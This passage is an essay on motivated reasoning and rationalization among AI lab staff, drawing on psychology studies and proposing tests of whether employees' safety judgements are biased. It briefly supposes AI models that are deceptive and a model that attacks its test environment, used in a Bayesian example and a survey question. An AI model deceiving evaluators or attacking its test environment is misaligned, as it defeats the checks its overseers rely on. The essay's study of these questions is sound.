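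The strongest reason to doubt someone's belief is that they would hold it whether or not it was true. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* gives the example of a virus that makes people think sunlight is extremely dangerous. Working at a lab is not much like having this virus. Kunda thought that people need plausible-looking reasons for what they want to believe, so an engineer who wants to think her company is careful would probably still notice if it stopped testing its models. Her wish to believe this is a reason for her to be less confident, but not to abandon the belief.

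In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip argues that when we notice that one of our own beliefs suits us very well, we should usually become less confident in it. One example is a billionaire who sincerely believes, on the basis of fairly sophisticated arguments, that income tax is theft.

Worsnip adds that people like beliefs that spare them a hard choice. A politician loyal to trade unions would rather believe that protecting American jobs from foreign competition also helps the world's poor. A lab employee might similarly believe that whatever makes the company grow also makes the world safer. An employee who admits that growth adds to the danger, and can say what the world gets in return, deserves a little less suspicion. The same is true of a critic who wants to ban advanced AI and admits that some people will die of diseases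 it might have cured.

### Why motivated reasoning is hard to prove

People who start with different beliefs should often read the same evidence differently. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a new model is deceptive, and Ben thinks the chance is 50 percent. Both think there is a 20 percent chance that the safety test is broken. A working test flags 90 percent of deceptive models and 10 percent of honest ones, while a broken test flags half of all models at random. The test flags the new model, and they update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for doing so:

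| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is deceptive, before the test | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that the model is deceptive, after the test | 19% | 82% |
| Chance that the test is broken, before the test | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the test is broken, after the test | 47% | 20% |

Anna made no mistake in doubting the test as soon as it gave an unwelcome result, though Ben might well think she is making excuses. By her estimates, a working test had only a 14 percent chance of flagging this model and a broken one had a 50 percent chance, so the flag is a reason to suspect the test. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) gives a simpler case. If ice cream manufacturers published a study showing that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to people's lives, readers would be right to search it for flaws.

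Motives can distort how much weight a person gives to new evidence. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* gives Bayes' rule as prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, if a test flags 82 percent of deceptive models and 18 percent of honest ones, after allowing for the chance that the test is broken, then a flag is evidence of deception with a likelihood ratio of about 4.6.

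Now suppose Carla also starts at 5 percent but badly wants the release to go ahead. She finds extra faults in the test, treats the ratio as 1.5 and ends up at 7 percent instead of 19. Dev has no such wish and uses the correct ratio, but he starts below 2 percent, so he also ends up at 7 percent. A survey taken only after the test would show no difference between them. Even surveys before and after might not show whether Carla was rationalizing, because she could say she has always thought such tests were weak, and in a real case she might have good grounds.

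Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this kind of problem undermines many experiments. In one common design, researchers tell some people that a piece of information comes from a political ally and tell others that the same information comes from an opponent. If the first group rates it more highly, researchers often infer that political motivation caused the difference. But changing the source can also change how reliable the information seems to someone with no such motive.

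One solution is to use evidence of known strength. In *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020), 501 Americans judged how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each judgment they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was right two-thirds of the time. Later they judged the statements again. Someone who first gave a statement a 20 percent chance of being true and then saw TRUE should have moved to 33 percent. In this study and a second one, people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the correct figures, and there was little sign that they were more partisan. This counts against Kunda's suspicion that careful thinkers may be more prone to bias, although several earlier experiments had seemed to support it.

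Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020), as summarized in Little and Nunnari's *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (2025), describes an even neater design. People first give an estimate that they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They then see a message, which may be false, saying whether the truth is above or below that estimate. Both messages should seem equally trustworthy, but people tended to trust a message more when it moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted. A researcher could try this with lab staff by asking, for example, how often their company's model attacked its test environment.

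### What makes something a rationalization?

Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion can be honest, and that it becomes rationalization only if the motive also biases the search. In one of their examples, a newspaper seller accidentally gives Dana a $20 bill instead of a $1 bill in change. She keeps it, telling herself that the seller is a fool, that he has sold her wet newspapers and that almost everyone would do the same. If a stranger had kept the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

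They suggest asking whether the person would have kept her belief if her stated reasons had been unavailable, and whether she would have accepted those reasons if she hadn't wanted the conclusion. Dana would have found another excuse, and she wouldn't have accepted the one she used from anyone else. But these questions can mislead, because a biased person sometimes has to give up a belief when she can't find a plausible reason for it, and sometimes happens to find a reason that would have convinced anybody.

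An engineer can therefore rationalize with a good argument. Schwitzgebel (2007) had already argued in *What is "Rationalization"?* that someone is still rationalizing, however sound her justification, if the wrong goals are guiding her reasoning. To decide whether the engineer's lab should continue, we need to judge her argument. Whether she is rationalizing mainly affects how much we should trust her judgement on questions we can't check.

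People can also acquire good reasons later, which Schwitzgebel and Ellis call basis shifting. An engineer who joined for the money may find a convincing safety case two years later and come to hold her view because of it. A rationalization can also outlast the motive behind it. Once Dana has decided that keeping the $20 was fine, she may reason fairly that someone else can keep extra change from a café.

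Schwitzgebel and Ellis doubt that people can catch their own rationalizations by watching themselves closely. Someone who searches her own mind for bias and finds none may just become more confident. Expertise doesn't seem to help much either, since professional philosophers were as easily swayed as other people by the order in which they read moral dilemmas. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also warn that accusing someone of rationalizing can itself be a rationalization, because it gives the accuser an excuse to dismiss the other person's views.

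They think the habit damages discussion. Suppose an engineer favours a release for one reason but gives another. If a colleague refutes the reason she gave, she will probably just look for a new argument, and the colleague never gets to criticize what actually convinced her.

### Can rationalizing be useful?

Cushman (2020), a psychologist at Harvard, argues in *Rationalization is rational* that rationalization often improves people's thinking. He points out that instinct, habit and social norms guide much of what people do, and that evolution and experience have made them fairly reliable. A baby pulls back from a ledge by instinct, without any belief about heights. If it then concludes that heights are dangerous, it has invented a reason that played no part in its action. But the belief is true and the baby can use it in new situations, so Cushman calls the invented reason a useful fiction.

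Some psychologists replied that rationalization usually makes reasoning worse, citing people who excuse violence or biased hiring. Others thought its effects were too weak to matter. In one experiment that Cushman had cited, researchers tricked people into thinking they had chosen one holiday destination over another, which shifted their preferences by only 0.06 points on a six-point scale. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka objected that rationalization sometimes leads to better decisions by making beliefs less accurate. For example, a safety researcher who overestimates the importance of her work might stick with a useful project she would otherwise abandon.

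Cushman accepts that people also rationalize in a self-serving way, and that this generally makes their reasoning worse. But he thinks most experiments underestimate useful rationalization, because researchers usually get participants to act randomly or unwisely, which leaves little to learn from their actions.

If an engineer at an AI lab feels uneasy about a release and only later works out that two test results contradict each other, her unease was useful evidence. If she feels comfortable because everyone around her is releasing models too, she should be more careful about trusting that feeling. Airline mechanics have corrected their habits after crashes, so a new mechanic has good reason to trust those habits. No lab has had the chance to correct its habits after an AI catastrophe, so the engineer's comfort is very weak evidence about the risk of one.

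### Five tests for the labs

An outsider can't usually tell whether one particular employee is rationalizing, but patterns across many employees would provide some evidence:

| What to check | Result that suggests rationalization | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Views recorded before joining | Staff become calmer than people who turned down the same job, even after both groups see the same evidence | Both groups change by about the same amount |
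| The same argument from a rival | Staff favour their own lab's argument more if they know whose it is before reading it | When they learn whose it is makes no difference |
| Conditions for stopping | When the condition comes true, staff explain it away | They stop, or change their work as they said they would |
| Shares vesting or sold | Staff become more worried soon after they are free to leave or sell | Their worry doesn't change at that point |
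| Acting at a cost | Staff support caution mainly when rivals would pay for it | They support it about as often when they would pay for it themselves |

80,000 Hours already advises people who are deciding whether to take lab jobs, so it could start recording their views now. It should ask for their reasons as well as their estimates. Carlsmith's essay is already such a record for one person. Suppose a recruit wrote in 2025 that she trusted Anthropic because it had promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind. When the company dropped that promise in February 2026, her confidence should have fallen at least slightly. If it stayed the same and she now gives a different reason, the promise probably wasn't why she trusted the company. She might have had several good reasons, so her case alone would prove little, but the same pattern in most of a hundred recruits would be hard to dismiss.

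University researchers could test reactions to a rival's argument without any lab's permission by recruiting volunteers from several companies. Swapping the company's name on a safety report isn't enough, for the reason Tappin and colleagues gave. An engineer may trust her own lab's report more because she knows its monitoring is better. Researchers could instead show some engineers the name before the report and others the name after it, since she has that knowledge either way. Little and Nunnari point out that the order in which a rational person receives information shouldn't affect her final belief.

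In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned Americans to argue for or against real ballot proposals. Among people who learned their side only after seeing the evidence, those who argued for a proposal were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 percent. A similar test at a lab could tell half the volunteers which company's safety report they were reading before they read it, and tell the other half afterwards. The order could also affect people because they tend to remember best what comes first and last, so the test should include outsiders with no stake in either company.

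In another experiment, Little and Nunnari told people which party tended to support a proposal, and found no such effect of order. Belonging to a lab may therefore bias people less than having to defend it. If so, executives and people who write safety reports are more likely to be biased than a typical engineer. Critics who argue against the labs for a living should take the test too, since Little and Nunnari speculate that activists and politicians may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters.

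Any employee could follow Benjamin Todd's advice and tell a friend outside the company what would make her leave. The friend should judge whether it has happened, because the employee will be tempted to interpret her own words generously. She might also learn that she chose a bad condition. To help tell this from an excuse, she could also write down what would reassure her. If she keeps finding fault with the conditions that would make her leave, but never with the ones that would reassure her, she is probably rationalizing.

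A researcher would need to question Anthropic staff before the next restrictions on sales lift to see whether selling shares changes anyone's estimate of the danger. Comparing staff by vesting date would be fairer than comparing those who sell with those who don't, because vesting dates depend largely on when someone joined, while worried people may be more likely to sell. Finding no change in the estimates wouldn't rule out rationalization. Most staff would still own plenty of shares, and even people who had sold everything might, like Dana, go on reasoning from a belief they had formed when it suited them.

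Conclusions that go against a person's interests are harder to explain as rationalizations. Schwitzgebel and Ellis mention philosophers who were persuaded by Peter Singer's argument that well-off people should donate most of their wealth, and who presumably would have preferred to keep their money. Coxon's forfeited shares are similar evidence, but repeated small sacrifices would be more informative, such as a manager delaying her own team's releases as readily as she criticizes other teams'. A lab's records could show who asked for delays and who would have lost money from them. An outside reviewer could check these records, as METR has already checked other private Anthropic data.

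### Do the remedies work?

Nobody seems to have tested whether AI staff make better judgements after naming a stop condition or giving up their shares. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a study by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner that gives some reason to try stop conditions. In the study, people assessed college applicants. When a Black applicant had excellent school grades but weaker exam scores, people who had scored high on a measure of prejudice tended to say that exam scores mattered more. When a Black applicant had the opposite record, they tended to say that grades mattered more. If they had ranked the two before seeing any applicants, they would have found it harder to adjust their standards this way. A stop condition also fixes the standard in advance, though an employee can still ignore it.

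More direct evidence supports forming a view before taking a side. In Little and Nunnari's experiment, people who learned their side late still leaned towards it, but about two-fifths less than those who learned it early. A lab could easily apply this by asking everyone at a release meeting to record their view of the test results before anyone learns who will write the case for release.

The evidence on removing a financial interest is less encouraging, since the flat-fee advisers in the business-valuation experiment still leaned towards their clients.

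Asking staff to think harder probably wouldn't help much. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments in which people followed their party's position less when they had information about the policy, but thinking harder alone had no such effect. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) attributes the work to Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London. By analogy, an engineer who can read the detailed test results may rely less on her company's verdict than one who sees only a summary.
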